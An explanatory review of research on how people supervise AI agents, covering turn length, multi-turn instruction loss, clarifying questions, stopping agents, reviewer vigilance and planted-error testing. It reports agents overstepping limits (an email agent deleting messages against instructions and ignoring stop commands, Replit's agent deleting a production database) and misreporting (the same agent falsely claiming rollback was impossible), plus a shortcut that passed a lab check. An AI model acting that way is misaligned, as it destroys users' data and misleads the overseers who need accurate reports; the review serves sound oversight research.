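An experiment with students seems to favour longer delegation. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code for the user to run, with OpenHands, an agent that runs and fixes code itself. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot.

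The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared two tools, one of which could set up the software and test its own work, while Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using the same agent. A user can benefit from an agent's ability to run code and still do better by giving it one piece of the job at a time.

Students who solved a task spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time on it with the agent, compared with 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The 12.5 minutes includes only the time between the agent's turns. With the agent's working time added, the total was 27.9 minutes, about as long as with Copilot, so a student who watched the agent throughout would have saved much less time.

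More than half of the students (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One student said it was "the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". Another was surprised that the agent had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. If the agent's turns had been shorter, that student could have objected after the first file.

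### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Short turns can also cause errors if the user spreads one instruction across several of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one per turn.

One of their examples is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the divided version, the model first gets only the question of when Jay will be ready. If the melting rate comes last, the model may already have answered "3 hours", and it then has to discard that answer instead of adjusting it.

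The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces. Models that received all the pieces together in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models tended to answer before they had enough information, make assumptions about what was missing, and then rely on their own earlier answers. The problem appeared with as few as two turns.

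Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that accuracy fell by up to 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. All five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also did worse, with large losses on database queries and commands to other software, which agents issue constantly.

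The loss isn't inevitable. In tests of systems that look up documents before answering, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance over multiple turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn performance. Users can't easily tell whether their agent's model has had such training, so it is safer to put everything they already know about the task into the first message.

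This advice is consistent with the success of Kumar and colleagues' step-by-step developers, who gave the agent a subtask it could finish and then checked the result. Laban's simulated users instead gave a model a fragment of a task it could not yet finish. Laban and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that tests built from separate subtasks overestimate how well models handle incomplete instructions.

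### Turns that carry feedback

Extra turns are more useful when the user tells the agent what went wrong. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 coding agents on 72 tasks with a simulated user whose descriptions could be vague or blame the wrong cause. Software tested the code after every turn. If the code failed, the simulated user answered any question the agent had asked or reported the most serious problem a user could see.

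After one turn, the best agent was Claude Fable 5.1, which had solved 31.9% of the tasks. After eight turns, the best was GPT-6-Astra, which had solved 81.9%. Some of this rise comes from the design of the tasks, since 22 of them contained a second issue for the user to raise later. The simulated user also had the test results, so it could not overlook a failure that the tests detected. Real users would probably correct fewer errors in eight turns, particularly when the program still appears to work.

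*SWE-INTERACT* (2026), in which agents attempted the same tasks with and without complete instructions, gives a less favourable comparison. When a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually, the strongest models solved only about half as many tasks, even though the user also inspected their work and asked for revisions. The feedback helped them recover most of what the user wanted, but passing the tests required completing the whole task.

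Long conversations can also break code that worked earlier. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns in which the user kept changing the requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who checks only the latest change would miss these losses, so the interface should also rerun the tests from earlier turns.

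### When a clarifying question helps

A clarifying question ends the turn early to get something the agent lacks. It can prevent an error if the user knows the answer, the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong, and the agent then uses the answer properly. In terms of probabilities, asking reduces errors when

chance the user answers correctly × chance the agent applies the answer > chance the agent guesses correctly.

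Suppose the hotel agent doesn't know whether the Lisbon travellers want one bed or two. If the user would answer correctly 95% of the time and the agent would apply the answer 90% of the time, asking would lead to the right choice about 86% of the time. The agent should ask if it would guess correctly only 60% of the time. If it would guess correctly 90% of the time, asking would slightly increase errors and interrupt the user. The results from Laban and colleagues suggest that the rate at which an agent applies the user's answer can be well below 100%.

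Repeating the earlier information helps the agent apply the answer. Laban and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models on four of their tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
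| All the pieces together in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Even when all the requests were restated at the end, the models scored well below what they had scored with a single message, probably because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. The Decoder reports that the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests and starting a new chat with the summary. An agent's user may also need to undo the agent's earlier work, because a new chat doesn't remove the files the agent created.

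Questions from the agent are especially useful for drawing out knowledge that the user wouldn't think to mention. Developers in *Sharp Tools* included their own knowledge of the code in 49% of prompts that asked for a new change, but 65% of prompts that asked the agent to revise one. They often seem to have realised what the agent needed only after seeing its attempt. A specific question could bring out the same knowledge before the agent writes any code. Vague questions are unlikely to, since Cursor's agent made mostly general follow-up suggestions and developers responded to only 7% of them.

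Agents often ask too few clarifying questions, according to *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,058 people set tasks for pairs of anonymous agents and chose the better one. People preferred agents that asked well-judged questions, but this doesn't show that the questions reduced errors, because people might like being consulted even when it makes no difference to the result.

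In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. In 35% of stops, Claude offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 12% it needed a password or other access without which it could not have continued.

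### Better monitoring or lost checks?

Experienced Claude Code users rely more on full automatic approval than new users do, but they also interrupt more of the agent's turns (about 9%, compared with 5%), which Anthropic sees as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The same figures could also mean that users catch fewer errors. Here are two invented groups of experienced users whose interruptions would look identical in the log:

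| Per 100 turns | Better monitoring | Lost checks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that contain an error | 10 | 40 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 9 | 9 |
| Interruptions that stop an error | 8 | 6 |
| Share of errors stopped | 80% | 15% |

The second group might have moved on to harder tasks, where the agent makes more mistakes. They might also often interrupt for other reasons, such as adding information.

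Counting interruptions also leaves out the errors that new users stop by rejecting permission prompts. Users reject about 3% of prompts. If a turn had five prompts and the rejections were independent, users would reject at least one prompt in 14% of turns. Users who give up these prompts could miss more errors than they catch through the extra four interruptions per 100 turns, although many rejections have nothing to do with errors.

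The experienced users may also have been more confident or more skilled than other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results was a heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an independent record of the agent's errors. They could then count how many errors users caught at a prompt, during the turn or afterwards, and measure how long each one took to catch. They would also have to follow the same users over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

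The February figures come from a time when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Anthropic has since made its automated reviewer the default, so many users stopped approving actions at about the same time, whether or not they felt ready to. Auditing their work from just before and after the change would show how it affected errors more clearly than comparing novices with experts. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automated reviewer produce about 25% more pull requests, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

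### What a stop has to do

A long turn gives the agent more time to do something irreversible. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of agent actions taken through its public API were irreversible. If that rate applied independently to every action, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 8% in a turn of 10 actions and about 80% in a turn of 200. The actual risk depends on the task, since an agent that only reads files can run for hours without doing lasting harm.

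Users therefore need a reliable way to stop an agent partway through. If the hotel agent's user notices that the agent has entered the wrong weekend, the stop command has to reach the agent, halt anything already under way, leave the booking in a state the user can recognize, and let the user undo what the agent has done.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Yue's own computer, to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for approval. By Yue's account, the agent began deleting emails instead. Yue could see this from a phone and sent messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it there. Yue thought the agent had lost the instruction to wait when it compressed its record of the conversation, which it had to do because the inbox was so large. If so, the length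 of the job helped cause the error.

A typed message is a weak way to stop an agent because the language model doesn't read continuously. It produces an instruction, such as a command to run, and the software around it carries that out and returns the result. The software can treat a message that arrives in the meantime in several ways:

- Hold it until the turn ends, which could be 45 minutes later.
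- Give it to the model before the next action, while letting the current one finish.
- Cancel the current action and give the model the message straight away.

Even if the model reads "stop" promptly, it still has to interpret it. "Stop using that website", for example, changes the instructions but doesn't end the task. A stop button is safer if it makes the surrounding software refuse any further actions, because it then doesn't depend on the model's understanding. The interface should also tell users how it will handle a message they send.

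The agent's speed also affects how much a user can stop. If an agent acts every five seconds, and the user takes 20 seconds to recognise a mistake and 10 to type a message, the agent will have taken about six more actions by the time the message is sent. Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. For example, a hotel's website may go on processing a payment after the agent's browser closes.

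A user who stops an agent partway through a turn needs to know what state the work is in. One developer in *Sharp Tools* saw the agent going wrong but let it finish, afraid that stopping it would break something. The fear was reasonable, because an agent that stops halfway through changing 20 files can leave a program that no longer runs. After a stop, it would help if the interface listed the actions that finished, those that did not, and any whose outcome is unknown.

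This uncertainty may help explain why the developers stopped the agent after only 11% of prompts, although they watched it work live after 84%. They stopped it in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. Users may become less comfortable as the agent does more, but longer responses also give them more time to react.

Undo features often cover only part of an agent's work. Cursor let developers reject changes to the code or return to an earlier point in the conversation, but the agent's commands could have permanent effects outside the code. While one developer was reading a test log, the agent ran unrequested tests and the log disappeared. Another developer had to give up on an issue after a long series of commands damaged the software setup. An interface that offers "undo" should state which effects it can reverse.

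Users also need to be able to try an undo themselves, without relying on what the agent says about whether it will work. When Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025, its user, the founder Jason Lemkin, had already told it to make no further changes. According to Lemkin, the agent then wrongly claimed that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have lost the data despite having a way to recover it.

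Tests with simulated users provide little evidence about whether people can stop an agent's errors mid-turn. For example, the simulated user in *SWE-Together* (2026) can't interrupt the agent during a turn. Better-performing agents needed fewer corrections in that benchmark, but the results can't show whether a person could have stopped the remaining errors in time.

### Knowing when to step in

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that product designers focus too much on the moment when a user intervenes. Users can step in effectively, for example by pressing a pause button, only if they know enough about the agent, can see the relevant actions and have real control over it.

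Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

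In that case, the result would have given no one a reason to stop the agent. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The user needed to see whether the agent had produced an average for every fly, which an interface could show as a count while the agent worked.

Another task required an agent to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the agent is analysing the wrong data, and Ryo can see this in seconds without reading the code.

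The plot doesn't reveal every mistake. For example, the programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one, respectively, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. A good visual check can help users intervene much faster on the errors it covers, but they need other checks for the rest.

Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few informative signs instead of everything the agent does. For the Lisbon booking, the interface could show the dates, total price and cancellation terms in a fixed place throughout the turn. The user could then notice the wrong weekend as soon as it appeared, without following each click.

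The fieldwork is better evidence about what users need than about how well they intervene. The laboratory's researchers usually let the agents finish before examining the results, so Passi and Singh couldn't measure how often a person with the right information would have stopped an error in time. The tasks also came from specialists who knew what a correct analysis looked like. Someone who delegates a task because they don't know how to do it would have trouble choosing the right signs to watch.

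### Supervising several agents

Long turns free users to start other agents, which then compete for the same attention. Researchers who study the supervision of robots estimate how many one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = time an agent can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1.

If a coding agent can work for 9 minutes before it needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. In every 12 minutes, the four agents need 3 minutes of help each, which takes up all of the user's time.

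The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of fan-out for real coding agents in 2025. In successful attempts, the students worked for 12.5 minutes and the agent for another 15.4. Dividing the total by the students' time gives a fan-out of about 2.2, so a student could have kept at most two agents busy. Newer agents can work alone for longer, but users may also need longer to review their work.

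The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the agents never need help at the same time. If each of the four agents in the example needed help a quarter of the time, at random moments, then whenever one needed help, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one other did too. An agent that waits for help only loses time, but one that continues on a wrong assumption may do more damage the longer the user is busy elsewhere.

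Switching between agents also takes time. If the user needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, an intervention takes 4 minutes instead of 3, and the fan-out falls from 4 to 3.25. Catching up can take much longer when a single task involves several agents. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

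Fan-out is also a poor guide to how many errors users will catch. If the user in the example skims each agent's work for 1 minute instead of checking it for 3, the fan-out rises from 4 to 10, even if the user now misses most of the mistakes. An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't ask for help after 9 minutes. If the user checks each agent after every 3 minutes of work to catch such mistakes, and each check still takes 3 minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.

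## Why do people accept finished work that is wrong, and what makes them check better?

Someone who runs several agents at once can't follow each of them, so they do most of their checking after an agent finishes. By then a mistake may be hard to see, because the result looks complete and passes its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how often programmers catch such mistakes.

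Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove that the code met every requirement.

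The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### How a check can miss the defect

One task was to write a function that works out each member's bill. It had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

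| Test | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

A programmer who ran the first two tests would learn nothing about refunds, even though the cancellation test covers a rule in the task. Only the refund test gives evidence about the faulty assumption. Even then, the programmer must realise that a bill of 40 is wrong, correct the code and check the correction.

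The researchers traced how far the checking got in all 71 cases, across the six tasks:

| How far the programmer got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
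| Fixed the defect after a specific test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

Programmers did more than the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so few defects were missed because they stopped at the required tests. They had the most trouble choosing what to test. They tested a specific risk in only 40 cases (56%), but each later step succeeded about 86% to 88% of the time. If they had tested a specific risk in every case and the later rates had stayed the same, they would have fixed about 46 defects. That estimate is optimistic, because people who don't think of a specific test may also be worse at interpreting one.

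Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work, but an agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may write a test that expects the incorrect bill of 40. One programmer did better by testing a case that the supplied example left out. The example for merging duplicate tags never mixed capital and lowercase letters, so the programmer tried that and the code failed.

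The kind of defect also made a large difference. Programmers fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases, but fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12. The billing instructions mention refunds, which may have prompted people to test them, whereas the timetable defect appears only if someone tests a class that starts exactly when another ends. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

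### Confidence, trust and actual checking

Programmers were almost equally confident on average whether they had fixed the defect (4.30 in the first three tasks) or missed it (4.12). If an interface displayed "Are you sure?" before accepting the work, they would give much the same answer in both cases.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

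Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair. On the tasks where they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which suggests that reading and thinking helped. Software that treated a pause as inattention could interrupt people while they were reading or thinking.

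Programming skill helped people fix silent defects, but experience with agents did not. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. An agent can let beginners produce code they can't check, yet less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident in their code.

People may also intend to check more carefully than they do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 engineering students to each judge seven AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, the students rated their trust in the system and said how they would use it on a similar task.

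The students chose to use the AI and verify its work in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Trust strongly predicted delegation, but even when trust was high, students chose to verify the AI's work or reject its help 79% of the time. These figures offer limited reassurance because the students never had to do the checking. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did extra checks in 92% of cases and still missed most of the defects.

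Chiatti and colleagues found that the odds of a student choosing to delegate more rose by about 22% with each successive task (plausible range 2% to 45%), even after they accounted for trust. Growing familiarity or fatigue could explain this. Some students could also inspect and edit a diagram of the events behind the AI's answer. These students were more willing to delegate, but their choices did not match their trust any more closely.

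### Do failures and feedback make people more careful?

A visible mistake can remind people to check. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%).

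This might mean that a single success is enough to restore people's trust, but the evidence is limited. The 50% comes from 12 people and the 9% from six. The paper also reports that programmers fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the 9% group, that rate doubles to 18%. Programmers fixed 39% of the defects that came before a visible failure, so failures didn't improve detection overall.

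Feedback was followed by a clearer improvement. After three tasks, the researchers showed programmers how their solutions had really performed, then gave them three more. The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects before the feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better:

| Share of silent-defect cases | Before feedback | After feedback |
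|---|---|---|
| Did extra checks | 92% | 91% |
| Tested a specific risk | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Practice could explain some or all of this improvement. By the second round, the programmers had used the interface and seen the kind of requirement in the tasks. The study had no group that completed both rounds without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of feedback. The feedback also revealed part of the study's purpose, and one programmer concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". Users of real agents rarely get such a strong hint or learn so quickly which of their approvals were mistakes.

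### Why people miss rare errors

A third of the tasks in this experiment contained a silent defect, and another third failed visibly. Silent defects are probably much rarer in everyday work, and people are more likely to miss a defect when defects are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

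A more reliable agent can still leave fewer missed errors in total, so the effect matters most when each remaining error does great harm, such as a missed weapon in a suitcase or a deleted database.

Specialists miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner. They are also less likely to look directly at the target, and more likely to dismiss it when they do. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention causes much of this. They had 60 people look for a T among L shapes, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the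 search or something else.

People found fewer targets when their minds had wandered, especially when the targets were rare. In most analyses, rarity explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, though Dewis and colleagues still believe it has some effect of its own. Their frequent questions may have brought people's attention back to the task, making mind wandering look less common than it normally is.

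Checking an agent's work is like looking for a letter in that both involve long stretches with nothing to find. But checking an agent's work is probably harder, because the user often doesn't know what the error will look like.

Some obvious remedies have done poorly in search experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet didn't help either. These results are a reason to doubt that people would catch many more errors if an interface disabled the "Accept" button for ten seconds or highlighted unread files.

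### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to make users think about the problem before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call features that do this cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

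The researchers compared three designs with two ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion immediately, and with no AI at all. In the first design, people decided before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs | No AI |
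|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, though people with no AI did even better on those questions. Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with an immediate suggestion, so forcing people to think may also have led them to reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than clicking or waiting.

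In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for the first two cases and wrong for the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were the most accurate.

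Making a first judgement can also make people reluctant to change it. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after accounting for which answers were correct.

The content of a prompt matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan before deciding whether to accept the AI's draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a more active task than reading a list the agent has prepared. Others had to predict what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both.

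The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. Combining it with the question about changing a step brought no further benefit. In a separate study with 12 people, participants considered the question about changing a step more helpful, although it had worked less well.

People can't write a whole program before they look at the agent's version, but they could predict the result of one test. For the billing task, an interface could display the question "If a member pays 40 and gets 40 back, what should the bill be?" The user would answer "0" before seeing that the code gives 40. Users would have to make a judgement, and their answers would provide useful evidence about the code. None of these studies tested such a prompt, and it would work only if the user thought of refunds or the interface generated a question about them.

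### Planting errors and changing reviewers

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding fictitious threats, such as guns or explosives, to their X-ray images. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it wasn't real. In the United States, screeners must take further training if their monthly results fall below a set standard. Becker and colleagues report that detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, although the detailed performance data are secret.

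In four experiments, Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that rarely appeared. The researchers added extra displays that always contained a target, and usually showed students where it was after they had answered. Students then found more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. In the fourth experiment, the detection rate for the most frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

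The benefit depended on the planted target resembling the real one. When students had to look for both T and O but only one appeared in the planted displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen most often. If a company planted only refund errors, its programmers might get better at finding those but no better at noticing back-to-back classes. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a variety of weapons might help screeners find weapons in general, but this hasn't been tested.

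The improvement seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common, since planted displays helped somewhat even without feedback. Students improved on both letters when they got feedback, but only on the more frequently planted one when they didn't. In earlier research, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

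Planted errors add a lot of reviewing when real errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10 silent errors in 1,000 results. To raise the error rate to one in ten, an employer would have to add 100 results with planted errors. If this raised the detection rate for real errors by 8 percentage points, as in the fourth experiment, reviewers would catch fewer than one additional real error for 100 extra reviews. That could be worthwhile for payments or medical records, but hardly for formatting. Rewards might direct attention with less extra work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

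Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed became more lenient towards agents' code. A fresh reviewer might avoid some of this decline. But a newcomer also has to learn the project, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did better in their second round than in their first. A company could test rotation by changing reviewers at random points and comparing how many planted errors the reviewers catch before and after each change.

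Another remedy is to have a second person repeat the check. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which this reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not, and they note that it may cost too much in practice.

### What better checking costs

The rarer defects are, the more review time it takes to catch each additional one. Suppose five extra minutes per result would raise detection from 40% to 80%. If one result in three contains a silent defect, reviewers need about 38 extra minutes for each additional defect they catch. If one in 100 does, they need about 21 hours. It makes more sense to reserve thorough checks for results that would do serious harm if wrong, or for requirements that the existing tests don't cover.

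The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment would add 50 minutes over 100 decisions. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5).

User ratings are a poor guide to which remedy works. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' interviews also favoured the less effective question. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could easily remove the feature that catches the most errors. But annoyance still matters, because users who dislike a check may switch it off or answer it without thinking.

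A simple warning takes much less effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that one made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. A warning may not be enough to help people catch silent defects, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of them despite being warned that passing tests proved little.

### Testing an interface with planted errors

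Researchers can also plant errors to measure whether an interface helps people catch them. A company could test a new review screen for the hotel agent as follows.

The chosen errors should come from real failures and include both obvious and silent ones, such as a booking for the wrong month and a non-refundable rate with a misleading label. Both versions of the interface need the same errors. Otherwise, one version could get an error like the billing defect (75% fixed) and the other an error like the timetable defect (8%), and the difference in results would come from the errors rather than the interface.

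Participants should know they are in a study, but not that it measures whether they catch errors. Researchers can explain the purpose afterwards. Ideally, each person should see only one planted error, because anyone who finds one will probably start looking for more. The error must also be unable to cause harm. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the dangerous command never ran.

Most of the bookings in the test should be correct, because participants would be far more alert than ordinary users if half were wrong. Some of the correct bookings should look unusual for a good reason, such as a high price during a festival. The correct bookings act as controls, showing whether the new screen helps people recognise errors or just makes them reject more bookings.

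The main measures are the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the time spent on each booking, including correct ones. Researchers should also ask why a person rejected a booking and check whether they corrected it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers recognised four defects that they then failed to fix.

The company should assign people to the old or new screen at random, and it needs enough of them. Suppose it wants to know whether the new screen raises detection from 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, to 30%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two detection rates and p̄ their average. The number of people needed in each group is

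n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. Here p̄ is 0.218, so

n = (1.96 × 0.584 + 0.84 × 0.572)² ÷ 0.164² ≈ 98.2.

Rounding up gives 99 people per group, or 198 in total, with one planted error each. The number depends strongly on the size of the improvement:

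| Detection with the new screen | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 534 |
| 30% | 99 |
| 50% | 25 |

The same formula gives the sample size needed to test whether a correct task cancels the effect of a visible failure. If the true rates were 50% and 9%, a study with one silent defect per person would need about 19 people in each group. It would need more if the true difference were smaller, as is common when a striking first result comes from a small sample.

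Giving each person several errors reduces the number of people needed, but it also makes participants more suspicious. The reduction is not proportional, because a careful person tends to catch more errors than a careless one. With m errors per person and a correlation of r between one person's results, researchers multiply the required number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For four errors and a correlation of 0.3, the 99 observations become about 188, or 47 people per group.

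Keeping errors rare makes the study longer. If 2% of bookings are wrong, each person has to review 50 to see one error. At a minute per booking, the 198 participants would need 165 hours in total. With ten bookings each, one of them wrong, they would need only 33 hours, but they would probably catch a larger share of the errors on both screens than they would in everyday use.
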